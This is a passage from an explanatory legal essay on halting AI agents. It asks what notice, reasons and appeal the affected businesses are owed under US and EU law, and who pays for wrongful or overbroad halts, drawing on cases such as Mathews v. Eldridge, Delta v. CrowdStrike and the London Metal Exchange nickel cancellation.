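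The difference between the cases makes sense because few countries would defend selling products made with stolen trade secrets, while countries disagree about when a person's privacy should outweigh the public's right to know. By the same reasoning, a worldwide order to stop agents that are attacking power stations would be easier to justify than one to stop a hiring agent that breaks only European rules.

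The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU or whose systems produce output for use there. But its halting powers mainly concern the EU market, so an American model provider could usually comply by blocking its European customers, much as OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In China, by contrast, the 2023 measures allow the internet regulator to ask other authorities to take technical steps against a service that breaks the rules from abroad.

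Suppose 100 of the 400 businesses in the purchasing case are in the EU and the Commission has grounds to restrict the model. If the provider blocked only those businesses, and the losses are spread evenly, the other 300 would still be losing $750,000 a minute. If the provider couldn't tell where its customers were, it might have to cut off all 400, as Anthropic did in June when it could not identify its foreign users. A regional order could then have unintended worldwide effects.

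## What notice, reasons and appeal are affected users owed?

As of December 2026, people in the United States whose agents are halted have few rights to an explanation or an appeal. If the government orders the halt, the company that receives the order can usually get a hearing, perhaps only after the halt, but its customers may not. If a company chooses to halt the agents, users' rights depend mostly on their contracts. In the European Union, platforms often owe users reasons and a way to complain, but the rules fit removed posts better than halted agents.

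### Three groups a halt affects

Suppose the US government orders the model provider in the purchasing case to halt. The order affects the provider, the four hundred operators, and third parties such as the operators' customers, with each group less protected than the one before it.

| | Model provider | Operators | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a US government order | Receives the order | Usually hear from the provider | Hear from the operators, if at all |
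| Hearing on a US government order | Usually, but perhaps afterwards | Perhaps, if the order targets them | Almost never |
| Rights if a US company halts by choice | Makes the decision, if it is the one halting | Whatever their contracts promise | Only claims against the operators |
| Rights if an EU platform halts by choice | None, unless it uses the platform itself | Often reasons and a complaint | Rarely any |

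Operators have a weak claim to a hearing when the government harms them only indirectly. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government decided to stop paying for care at a Philadelphia nursing home that no longer met its standards. Residents wanted a hearing first, because they would have to move. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly.

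An order to stop a whole model resembles that case, but an order to suspend a named operator's account does not, because the government has singled out that operator. A narrow halt may therefore give each affected business a better claim to a hearing than a broad one.

An operator also needs to show that it lost something the Constitution protects. A business that has paid for a year's access to a model probably has a property right in its contract, but one whose provider may end its access at any time has a much weaker claim.

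### Why the US government may act first

The Constitution forbids the government to take property "without due process of law", which normally means a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for emergencies.

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry for destruction, saying it had gone bad. The company said the poultry was sound and refused. According to its complaint, the inspectors then let nothing in or out of the warehouse, which held about $2 million of customers' goods.

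In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Court held that the city could destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. The company argued that there was no emergency because the poultry would keep for three months in storage. The Court answered that somebody might have to guard the poultry all that time, and left the legislature to decide whether the danger justified destroying food before a hearing. The owner or the warehouse could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to prove that the food had been unfit.

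That later lawsuit made the seizure fair because the inspectors' finding did not bind the owner in court. Such a lawsuit offers less protection today because officials are immune from many damages claims. The Court also remarked that closing the company's whole business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", though the company's lawyer chose not to press the point. An official who stopped ten thousand agents to reach a few hundred faulty ones would invite the same criticism.

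The Court set out a more general test in a case about disability benefits. Officials had decided from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and they stopped his payments without first holding a hearing. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake, and how far more safeguards would reduce it
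- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost, even though the wait for a final decision was more than a year. He had been able to answer in writing before the payments stopped, the decision rested mainly on medical reports, and he would receive back pay if he won.

In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court considered how long a suspended bank official can be made to wait for a hearing. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after the hearing. The Court unanimously accepted this timetable. It gave particular weight to the indictment, because an independent body had already found probable cause to believe he had committed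 a crime.

A halt on agents would usually lack that kind of independent check. It would also be much shorter than the banker's suspension, which makes *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) a closer comparison. New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court let the state suspend him before a hearing but required one promptly afterwards, because otherwise he would probably serve the whole suspension before anyone heard his side. A five-hour halt on agents would almost always end before a formal hearing could start, so the government would need a much faster way to correct mistakes.

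### The three *Mathews* factors in the purchasing case

The full halt costs lawful users $2 million an hour, or $5,000 for the average business. That is a serious loss, but usually a smaller threat to someone's livelihood than losing disability benefits. However, Eldridge could count on back pay if he won, while a halted business has no similar assurance of compensation for lost sales.

The risk of a mistake is high in the first few minutes, when a loop looks much like heavy restocking. Asking each business whether it wanted the orders would help much more than a formal hearing, which would be slow. The business could answer with its order and delivery records, which officials can mostly assess on paper, as with Eldridge's medical reports.

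The government's interest is in stopping the loop quickly. Even one day's notice would allow up to $1.44 billion in unwanted orders, so a court would almost certainly let the government halt the loop before giving notice, if a law authorised the halt.

The balance changes once a business sends in its records. Restarting a business whose agents are still looping costs $150,000 an hour, thirty times as much as keeping an innocent one halted. The government should therefore let a business restart once the chance that its agents are still looping falls below one in thirty. If an official could establish that from a short order log, a wait of weeks like the one in *Mallen* would be hard to defend.

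### Notice and appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, still a bill in the US House of Representatives, includes an appeal process. Under the July 2026 draft, a company has 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The request does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review it.

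A company that waited the full 48 hours and received no reply would be halted for a week before the Secretary's time to reply ran out. It would then have 53 days left to go to court, and the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Treating silence as refusal prevents the Secretary from stalling by ignoring the request, but it also lets the Secretary refuse without explaining why.

Only the company that received the order may use this process. It must tell operators and users, "to the extent practicable," that the order exists and how it might affect them. The notice doesn't have to give the Secretary's reasons. The Secretary must report the basis for the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. The bill also exempts non-public information that the company submits from freedom-of-information laws, so an operator might be unable to obtain the evidence behind the halt.

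The operators would therefore depend on the provider to appeal for them, and the provider might not want to. It loses fees during a halt, but it may also welcome the chance to fix its model or want to stay on good terms with the government. Even a provider that did appeal would be defending its whole service and might know little about whether one business's agents had worked properly.

An operator could try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, but *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984) would be an obstacle. In that case, the Supreme Court held that consumers could not use that law to challenge federal milk-price orders, because Congress had set up a review process for milk handlers and left consumers out. A court could interpret the AI Kill Switch Act the same way. An operator could probably still bring a constitutional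 claim, because courts require clear evidence that Congress meant to exclude such claims.

Customers also had limited options in June, when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export statute exempts the department's decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A customer such as Legion LegalTech therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is usually harder than showing that an agency acted unreasonably.

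### Why the US Constitution rarely applies to private halts

Due process limits what Justice Powell called "governmental decisions", so an affected user usually has no constitutional right to notice or a hearing when a marketplace, cloud host or model provider chooses on its own to stop an agent.

Private companies generally do not owe their customers constitutional due process, even when they provide an essential service. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private utility in Pennsylvania cut off a woman's electricity, and she argued that due process entitled her to notice and a hearing first. The Supreme Court treated the disconnection as a private decision, even though the state licensed and regulated the utility, which may have had a monopoly in her area. If an electricity company does not owe its customers due process, a court is unlikely to require it of a company that runs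 an AI model.

A user may have a constitutional claim if the government was responsible for a company's decision. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the government can be responsible if it coerced the company or encouraged the decision so strongly that the choice was really the government's. Regulating the company or approving of what it did is not enough. If an official threatened the card network until it blocked all four hundred businesses, the businesses could argue that the government had halted them without a hearing. They would first need evidence of the threat, which the official and the network might both want to keep secret.

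Legislatures can require notice, reasons and appeal even where the Constitution does not. State regulators commonly make utilities warn customers before disconnecting them for unpaid bills, and a state could require model providers to give reasons for suspending an account. Until one does, an American operator usually has only the notice and appeal rights in its contract.

### Reasons and complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

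The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users three rights that Americans would normally have only by contract.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give an affected user specific reasons when it restricts their content, payments or account because their content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Hosting services here include cloud services, marketplaces and social networks. The service must give its reasons by the time the restriction starts. They must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court held that X, formerly Twitter, had broken this rule when it restricted a Dutch researcher's account without properly explaining why.

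Article 20 requires online platforms to give users access to a free electronic complaint system for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, so a platform can't leave it entirely to software. If a complaint shows that the user's conduct did not justify the restriction, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in complex cases. It cannot impose its decision on the platform, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. Either side can still go to court.

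The rules vary by company, and banks have separate ones under the payment services directive.

| Company that halts in the EU | Reasons | Internal complaint | Outside dispute settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or large marketplace | Article 17, if it applies | Article 20 | Article 21 |
| Small marketplace | Article 17, if it applies | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |
| Cloud host | Article 17, if it applies | Not required, unless it also runs a platform | Not required, unless it also runs a platform |
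| Model provider | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Bank | Required when it blocks a card, with exceptions | Must normally reply within 15 business days | Available to consumers; countries may exclude businesses |

A small marketplace has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. How the Act applies to model providers is unclear because lawyers disagree about whether answering prompts counts as hosting. A provider that stores a customer's files may be hosting them, but the Act may still not cover its decision to stop running the model.

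The rights under the Digital Services Act depend on why the platform acted. If a marketplace removes an agent's fake reviews and suspends its account, the operator clearly has a right to reasons and to complain. The operator's rights are less clear if the agent was suspended for repeating the same order in a loop, because the marketplace may say that it stopped faulty behaviour and made no judgement about content. The operator could reply that an order is information it gave the marketplace, and that the marketplace's terms forbid repeat orders. If that argument failed, an innocent business suspended because its agent malfunctioned would have fewer rights than one accused of posting fake reviews. Lawmakers could prevent this strange result by extending the duty to give reasons to every account suspension.

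### The EU regulation on platforms' business users

The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 gives extra protection to businesses that sell to consumers through marketplaces and similar services. A marketplace must give a seller reasons before or when it suspends the seller's account. It must normally give 30 days' notice before closing the account altogether, though it can act faster when the law requires it or the seller has repeatedly broken its terms. The seller can complain through the marketplace's internal system, and the marketplace's terms must name at least two mediators.

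The regulation protects businesses that sell through a marketplace, not the purchasing businesses. It also excludes sellers that deal only with other businesses, and online payment services. Small marketplaces do not have to run the complaint system or name mediators.

A paper seller that lost orders when the agents stopped would have no claim under the regulation either, unless the marketplace had restricted the seller's own account.

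The regulation remains in force, but most of it may soon be repealed. The European Commission proposed the repeal in November 2025, arguing that the Digital Services Act had made much of the regulation redundant (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). This proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament had not adopted its own by 25 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

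Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, borrows definitions from the P2B Regulation. He argues that legislators would have to renegotiate the Act before repealing the regulation. Sellers would mainly lose the 30 days' notice, which the Digital Services Act does not require.

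### When a European authority orders the halt

European operators are in a weaker position when a public authority orders the halt. If the Commission restricts a general-purpose model, the provider normally has a chance to respond first, but its customers have no equivalent right. To challenge the decision in the EU's courts, a customer would generally have to show that the decision was of "direct and individual concern" to it. Since 1963, the Court of Justice has interpreted this to mean that the decision must affect the person in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. One business among a model's thousands of customers would rarely qualify. If a national authority made the order, national law would decide who could sue.

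When an authority orders a service to remove illegal content, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the service to tell the affected user about the order, the reasons for it and how to challenge it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require only a notice of the order and its likely effects.

### One innocent operator, hour by hour

Suppose one of the four hundred businesses is a stationery wholesaler whose 25 agents never had the fault. A complete halt of these agents costs it $5,000 an hour. The halt begins at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and the table compares three ways it could happen. In the American and European private cases, all three marketplaces separately suspend the wholesaler's accounts. The US government case assumes that the AI Kill Switch Act is law and that the Secretary has grounds to halt the whole model.

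| Time and loss so far | US marketplaces, on terms like eBay's | US government | EU marketplaces, if the Digital Services Act covers the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m.: nothing | The wholesaler may learn of the halt only when its orders fail | The provider must notify it as soon as practicable, without necessarily giving reasons | The marketplaces owe it reasons |
| 10 a.m.: $5,000 | It can send its records, but nobody has to reply | It can ask the provider to appeal | It can file a free complaint |
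| Wednesday, 9 a.m.: $240,000 | It can ask a court for an emergency order | The provider's time to seek reconsideration ends | The marketplaces must handle the complaint in a "timely" way, with no fixed deadline |
| The next Monday: $840,000 | A court may still be considering its request | Silence from the Secretary now counts as refusal | It can go to an outside body or a court if it has not already |
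| Day 60: $7.2 million | Its lawsuit probably continues | The provider's time to go to court ends | The outside body may still be deciding |

The larger losses are unlikely, because the wholesaler's staff would start buying by hand or through other sellers. But that would weaken its request for an emergency court order in the United States, just as Parler weakened its own request by conceding that money could cover much of its loss.

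A five-hour halt would cost the wholesaler $25,000 and end before any of the later steps. The European wholesaler would still have an advantage, because the reasons it received might show that the marketplaces had confused its agents with faulty ones. It could then send the right records within the first hour. An American marketplace could voluntarily offer the same help by including a reason and a contact address in the suspension notice, which would take little effort.

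A school waiting for paper from the wholesaler would have none of these rights in either place. It could ask the wholesaler for a refund or buy elsewhere, but no marketplace, model provider or official would owe it an explanation for the missing delivery.

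## Who pays for a halt that was wrong or too broad?

In the United States and Europe, when a wrongful halt stops a business's agents, the business usually bears most of the loss. Companies use contracts to limit what they owe their customers, and governments are rarely liable for emergency decisions. A business can persuade a court that a government halt was unlawful and still receive nothing, as a shipping company found after the 2010 ban on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico.

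### What the contract lets a customer recover

A business that wants compensation from its model provider must first show that the halt broke the contract. This is difficult under terms like Anthropic's, which allow suspension on a reasonable belief, because a halt can be mistaken and still meet that standard. It is harder still under terms like eBay's, which allow suspension for any reason. DataCell won damages from its payment processor only because the processor had promised a service and had no good grounds for withdrawing it.

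If the halt breached the contract, the contract usually excludes some losses and caps damages for the rest. Anthropic's June 2025 business terms exclude lost profits and limit other damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individuals cap damages at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

A contract's exclusion of lost profit often matters more than its cap on damages. Suppose a halt costs a business $4,500 in lost profit and $500 in overtime for staff who place orders by hand. If the contract excludes lost profit, the business can claim at most the $500, however high the cap is.

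Courts do not always enforce these limits. In New York, a cap does not protect a company that was grossly negligent, meaning it showed reckless indifference to other people's rights. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at an alarm company ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper because he had misunderstood a call from the building. New York's highest court held that a jury could find gross negligence, which would make the contract's limits unenforceable.

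California law governs both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot limit its liability for wilful injury but can limit it for a breach of contract that violates no other legal duty. A liability cap might therefore still protect a provider that knowingly suspended the wrong customer, unless the customer could identify a separate tort. In Britain, a cap in a company's standard terms must generally be reasonable.

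National Law Review's *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (2025) advises businesses to negotiate in advance what triggers a stop, whether the customer keeps paying during it and who is liable, because ordinary suspension clauses are unlikely to be clear enough. This is good advice for a large customer, but a business with 25 agents will probably have to accept the standard terms.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

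The best-known current dispute over a liability cap, between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike, arose from an accident. In July 2024, CrowdStrike, which now sells an AI kill switch, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update to its security software. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, although Gizmodo notes that the airline also saved $50 million on fuel.

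CrowdStrike's lawyer told Delta that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October. Its best hope of recovering more than the cap is to prove gross negligence.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She pointed to Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer. She also let Delta pursue a computer trespass claim, though CrowdStrike argued that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems.

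Accounts of the ruling differ. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reports that all but two withdrawn claims can go to trial. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge threw out the most serious allegations, including fraud, and that the ruling suggests the contract will still cap any damages. A Georgia judge can dismiss a case this early only if it is certain to fail, so the ruling is weak evidence that Delta will win. No verdict appears to have followed.

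CrowdStrike stopped its customers' computers by accident, whereas a company that halts agents does so deliberately, usually under a clause that allows it. But the amount of checking matters in both cases. A model provider that cut off four hundred businesses without looking at one order log would resemble a software company that didn't test its update on one computer. The provider would have a better excuse, because the loop costs $1 million a minute, while CrowdStrike could have delayed its update.

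### People without a contract

People who have no contract with the company that halted the agents are not bound by its liability cap, but they seldom have a claim. Courts in the United States and Britain generally refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property.

The English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972) shows how strict this rule is. Contractors digging up a road cut the electricity to a factory for more than 14 hours. This damaged the metal in the furnace, and the Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the damage and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused to award £1,767 for the lost profit on four more batches that the factory could have melted if the power had stayed on. Most losses from a halt on agents resemble the loss on those four batches, which did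 not result from damage to property.

The California Supreme Court took a similar view in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas leak near Los Angeles had forced thousands of households to move out, and local businesses had lost their customers. The court accepted that the businesses had suffered, but it saw no sensible way to decide which of them could sue. The same problem would arise if a model provider halted thousands of agents, because each operator has customers who have customers of their own.

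California makes an exception for some special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), an airport restaurant could sue a builder who was late renovating its premises, even though the builder's contract was with the airport's owner. The builder knew that a delay would hurt that restaurant in particular. A cloud host that had agreed to run a delivery agent for one named hospital might be in a similar position.

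A claim for interference with contract does not depend on negligence, but the claimant usually has to show that the interference was improper. A marketplace might be liable if it invented a safety problem to halt a competitor's agents, but probably not if it honestly mistook their heavy restocking for a loop.

### Injunction bonds

When a US federal court orders a halt at someone's request, the applicant puts up security under Rule 65, usually a bond, to pay anyone the court wrongly restrains. The federal government doesn't have to provide it.

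The bond normally limits what the restrained party can recover. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Buddy Systems Inc v. Exer-Genie Inc* (OpenJurist) that a party cannot recover damages for a wrongful preliminary injunction if there was no bond. If there was one, courts presume that the restrained party may recover its provable losses up to the bond amount, according to the opinion in *OTR Wheel v. West* (FindLaw), where the bond was $3 million.

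A small bond can leave a large loss uncovered. In 1987, Eastern Airlines planned to cut 68 maintenance jobs at Boston's airport, and a union obtained an injunction against it. Eastern got the injunction overturned on appeal and sought more than the $50,000 bond, but the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, limited its recovery to that amount. In the purchasing case, $50,000 would cover 90 seconds of the lawful users' losses.

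As an exception, the bond does not limit claims to recover money the applicant gained from the injunction, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Dass v. Tosco Corp* (2008).

Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond when Amazon sought an injunction to keep Perplexity's Comet browser out of customers' accounts. It based the figure on its market valuation and argued that it would lose its lead in AI shopping and its whole investment in Comet. Judge Chesney required no bond, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). She reasoned that the injunction did not put the whole company or browser at risk, since Comet could still be used on the rest of the web. The record also had too little information for her to estimate the loss from Amazon accounts alone.

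The appeals court later vacated the injunction, but Perplexity has little to claim because, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues point out in *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?* (2026), the order never took effect. If it had been in force from March to August, Perplexity would have had five months of losses and no bond to claim against. A company in that position would do better to offer evidence of a smaller loss, such as its monthly income from purchases on Amazon, than to ask for the company's entire value.

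Judges have wide discretion over the amount of the bond, and may set it at zero if there is no evidence that the injunction will cause damage. But they cannot always ignore the bond. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, rejected an order in *Otsuka v. Hetero* that had skipped it, according to *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer*.

Only the parties to the case can claim on a bond, so a bond would not have helped shoppers who relied on Comet, or the No-IP customers whom Microsoft cut off in 2014. English courts normally make the applicant promise to pay for any losses that the court later thinks the applicant should cover, and they can extend that promise to people outside the case.

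### Claims against the US government

Nobody can sue the US government for damages unless Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many claims over the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function". Courts ask whether the official had a choice to make and, if so, whether that choice could involve questions of policy.

The discretionary function exception does not protect the government when an official ignores a clear rule, because the rule leaves the official no choice to make. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that officials had licensed it without the required test data. But the exception covers much ordinary supervision. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the largest shareholder of a struggling Texas savings bank claimed $100 million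 over regulators' involvement in its daily running. The Court held that the exception protected the regulators' decisions.

The Tort Claims Act's exception for discretionary decisions would almost certainly cover a decision about whether to shut down an AI model, and for how many users, because it involves weighing danger against disruption. The exception applies even if the official abused that discretion. It would be harder to apply if the official halted the wrong operator by typing the wrong name. But the Act also bars claims for interference with contract rights, and an operator cut off from its model has lost little else.

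The other possible source of compensation is the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts are reluctant to treat an emergency order to stop work as a taking. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close so that miners would mine more useful metals instead. The mines stayed closed for almost three years, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had neither taken over nor used the mines.

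An operator has an even weaker claim to compensation when the order goes to its model provider. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract, and so owed the buyer nothing. By the same reasoning, an order to stop a model does not take the contracts of the businesses that use it.

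Landlords have recently had more success. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit let them seek compensation for a federal ban on evictions during the pandemic, even though the agency had lacked the power to impose it. That part of the decision could help a company challenging a halt of doubtful legality, such as the June order against Anthropic's models. The rest is less helpful because the court relied on the ban having forced landlords to keep tenants on their property, and a halt does not force an operator to accept anyone on its property.

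### The 2010 drilling moratorium

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The order stopped work on 33 wells, although the department had not found them faulty.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which shipped supplies to drilling rigs, sued over the moratorium along with other companies. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman in New Orleans blocked it. He found that the department had not justified so broad a moratorium and had wrongly implied in its report that outside engineers supported it. The engineers had reviewed the report's safety recommendations but not the six-month moratorium.

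Hornbeck won its case, but drilling did not resume. The department announced the same day that it would issue a new moratorium. It issued the order on 12 July, with more evidence and similar effect, and kept it in place until October.

Judge Feldman then held the department in contempt for defying his injunction and ordered it to pay Hornbeck's legal fees of more than half a million dollars. In November 2012, a federal appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one, so Hornbeck didn't recover even its legal fees. The court reasoned that the injunction had barred the department from enforcing the first moratorium but not from issuing a second.

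BP, which owned the well, set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs, under an agreement with the White House. But in 2016 a federal judge held that businesses could not recover their losses from the moratorium under the federal oil pollution law, because the government's decision, not the spilled oil, had caused them. If a court applied that reasoning to agents, lawful operators stopped by an overbroad government halt might be unable to recover their losses from either the government or the company whose faulty model prompted it.

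### The EU's test for a serious breach

An EU institution must pay for harm it causes only if it broke a rule meant to give rights to individuals, the breach was "sufficiently serious", and the breach directly caused the loss. Similar conditions apply when a member state breaks EU law. If an institution has broad discretion, a breach is serious enough only when the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on that discretion.

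The case of Artegodan, a German drug company, shows how demanding this is. In March 2000, the European Commission ordered member states to withdraw approval for slimming drugs containing amfepramone. Artegodan challenged the order, and the EU's courts annulled it because the Commission lacked the power to make it. The company then claimed about €1.4 million for lost sales.

Artegodan lost its damages claim in 2010 and again on appeal in 2012. The rules on which authority could act were not meant to protect drug companies, so the Commission did not owe Artegodan damages for breaking them. The Commission had also misapplied the test for withdrawing a drug, but the legal and scientific questions were complex enough to make the mistake excusable. A Commission decision to withdraw an AI model would raise questions at least as complex, so the model's provider could get the decision annulled and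 still receive no damages.

### The London Metal Exchange nickel case

In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange, the world's main market for industrial metals, halted nickel trading and then cancelled that morning's trades, worth about $12 billion. The traders who lost their profits sued and recovered nothing.

On Monday 7 March, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $48,078 at the close. Trading reopened at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, and shortly after 6 a.m. the price reached $101,365. The LME suspended the market at 8.15 a.m. At 12.05 p.m., it announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight.

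The London Metal Exchange cancelled the trades because it feared that several members would default on the deposits its clearing house would otherwise have had to demand. The clearing house stands between every buyer and seller and pays if one of them defaults, so it collects deposits, called margin, that rise and fall with the price. If the morning's trades had stood, members would have had to find about $19.75 billion at short notice, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024).

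Elliott, an American hedge fund, had bet since 2021 that the price of nickel would rise. It had options to buy at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne, and that morning it agreed to sell at the much higher market price. Elliott said the cancellation cost it $456 million. Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*.

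A British statute protects the LME from damages claims over its regulatory work, much as American courts protect stock exchanges. The statute makes exceptions for bad faith, which Elliott didn't allege, and for breaches of human rights. Elliott and Jane Street therefore argued that the LME had violated their right under the European Convention on Human Rights to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions.

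The High Court rejected both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The Court of Appeal gave these answers to the main arguments:

| Elliott's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The LME had no power to cancel the trades, and no published policy on when it would | Its rules allowed cancellation in exceptional cases, and this power needed no published policy |
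| The LME should have heard from Elliott first | The emergency left no time for that |
| The LME should have investigated why the price had risen | It could see that the market was disorderly without knowing the cause |
| Elliott's trades were its possessions | They were, but the LME's power to cancel had always qualified them |

Stephenson Harwood's *Court of Appeal finds for London Metal Exchange* explains that the court also said the cancellation would have been justified even if it had interfered with Elliott's possessions. Elliott's complaint about fairness had some merit, since other traders had telephoned the LME's chief executive that morning and at least one had urged him to cancel. But even with trading suspended, the margin decision was only hours away.

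The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal on 29 January 2025, and three other groups of traders then dropped their claims, according to the LME's *Judicial review* page.

Seven weeks later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, fined the LME £9,245,900, its first fine against an exchange of this kind. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), the LME had automatic "price bands" that rejected trades too far from recent prices. Its junior staff in Hong Kong thought the bands were there to catch typing errors, so when the bands blocked genuine trades overnight, the staff widened them and then switched them off at 4.49 a.m. The price rose from $60,000 to over $100,000 in the next 79 minutes. Nobody told the senior managers in London, who learned about the bands only a day or so after they had cancelled the trades.

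The FCA faulted the LME's training, written policies and arrangements for alerting managers. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) reports that the FCA did not find that the cancellation was wrong, and that the LME stressed in its reply that the FCA had not found that the price bands could have prevented the disorder. The LME has since added a 15% limit on daily price movements.

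The court decisions and the fine are consistent, because the courts judged the LME's choice on Tuesday morning, while the FCA judged its preparations over four years. But the fine was only about 2.6% of Elliott's claimed loss, and none of it went to the traders. A system like this can discourage careless halts without compensating anyone, although a larger fine would discourage them more.

### A one-hour halt in the purchasing case

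Suppose there was never a loop, and the model provider halted all ten thousand agents for an hour because it misread heavy restocking as a fault. The halt cost the four hundred businesses $2 million, or $5,000 each on average. Each business pays the provider $1,000 a month, and the contract caps damages at one month's fees.

If the halt broke the contract, the average business could recover at most $1,000, and the provider would pay at most $400,000 in total. The businesses would bear the other $1.6 million. If the contract also excluded lost profit, and only $500 of each business's loss was overtime, the provider's maximum would fall to $200,000.

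Under the cap, businesses with the largest losses recover the smallest share of them. A business that missed a $20,000 profit during that hour could recover at most $1,000, while one that spent $600 on overtime could recover all of it.

The result would be different if someone else had caused the halt.

| Who caused the halt | Most the average business could recover of its $5,000 |
|---|---|
| Model provider, in breach of contract | $1,000, or $500 if the contract excludes lost profit |
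| Model provider, grossly negligent, where that defeats the cap | $5,000 |
| One marketplace, on terms like eBay's | Probably nothing |
| Competing marketplaces that broke US antitrust law together | $15,000, because antitrust damages triple |
| A federal court, with a $50,000 bond | $125, if all 400 businesses were parties and shared it equally |
| The US government | Probably nothing |
| The European Commission | Nothing, unless its breach was sufficiently serious |

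A business could also claim on its own insurance, but policies that cover computer failures commonly pay only after a waiting period of several hours, which would exclude a one-hour halt. After a longer halt, the insurer might argue that someone else has already compensated the business. United Airlines' insurer is refusing to cover the airline's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, saying that third parties have already compensated it in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

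The average business reaches the $1,000 cap after 12 minutes. After that, the provider owes it no further damages however long the halt lasts, so the contract gives the provider little reason to hurry the restart. A cap that rose with each hour of the halt would fix this. At $1,000 an hour, a five-hour halt would cost the provider up to $2 million in damages, and the businesses would bear the other $8 million.

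## Who pays when a halt comes too late?

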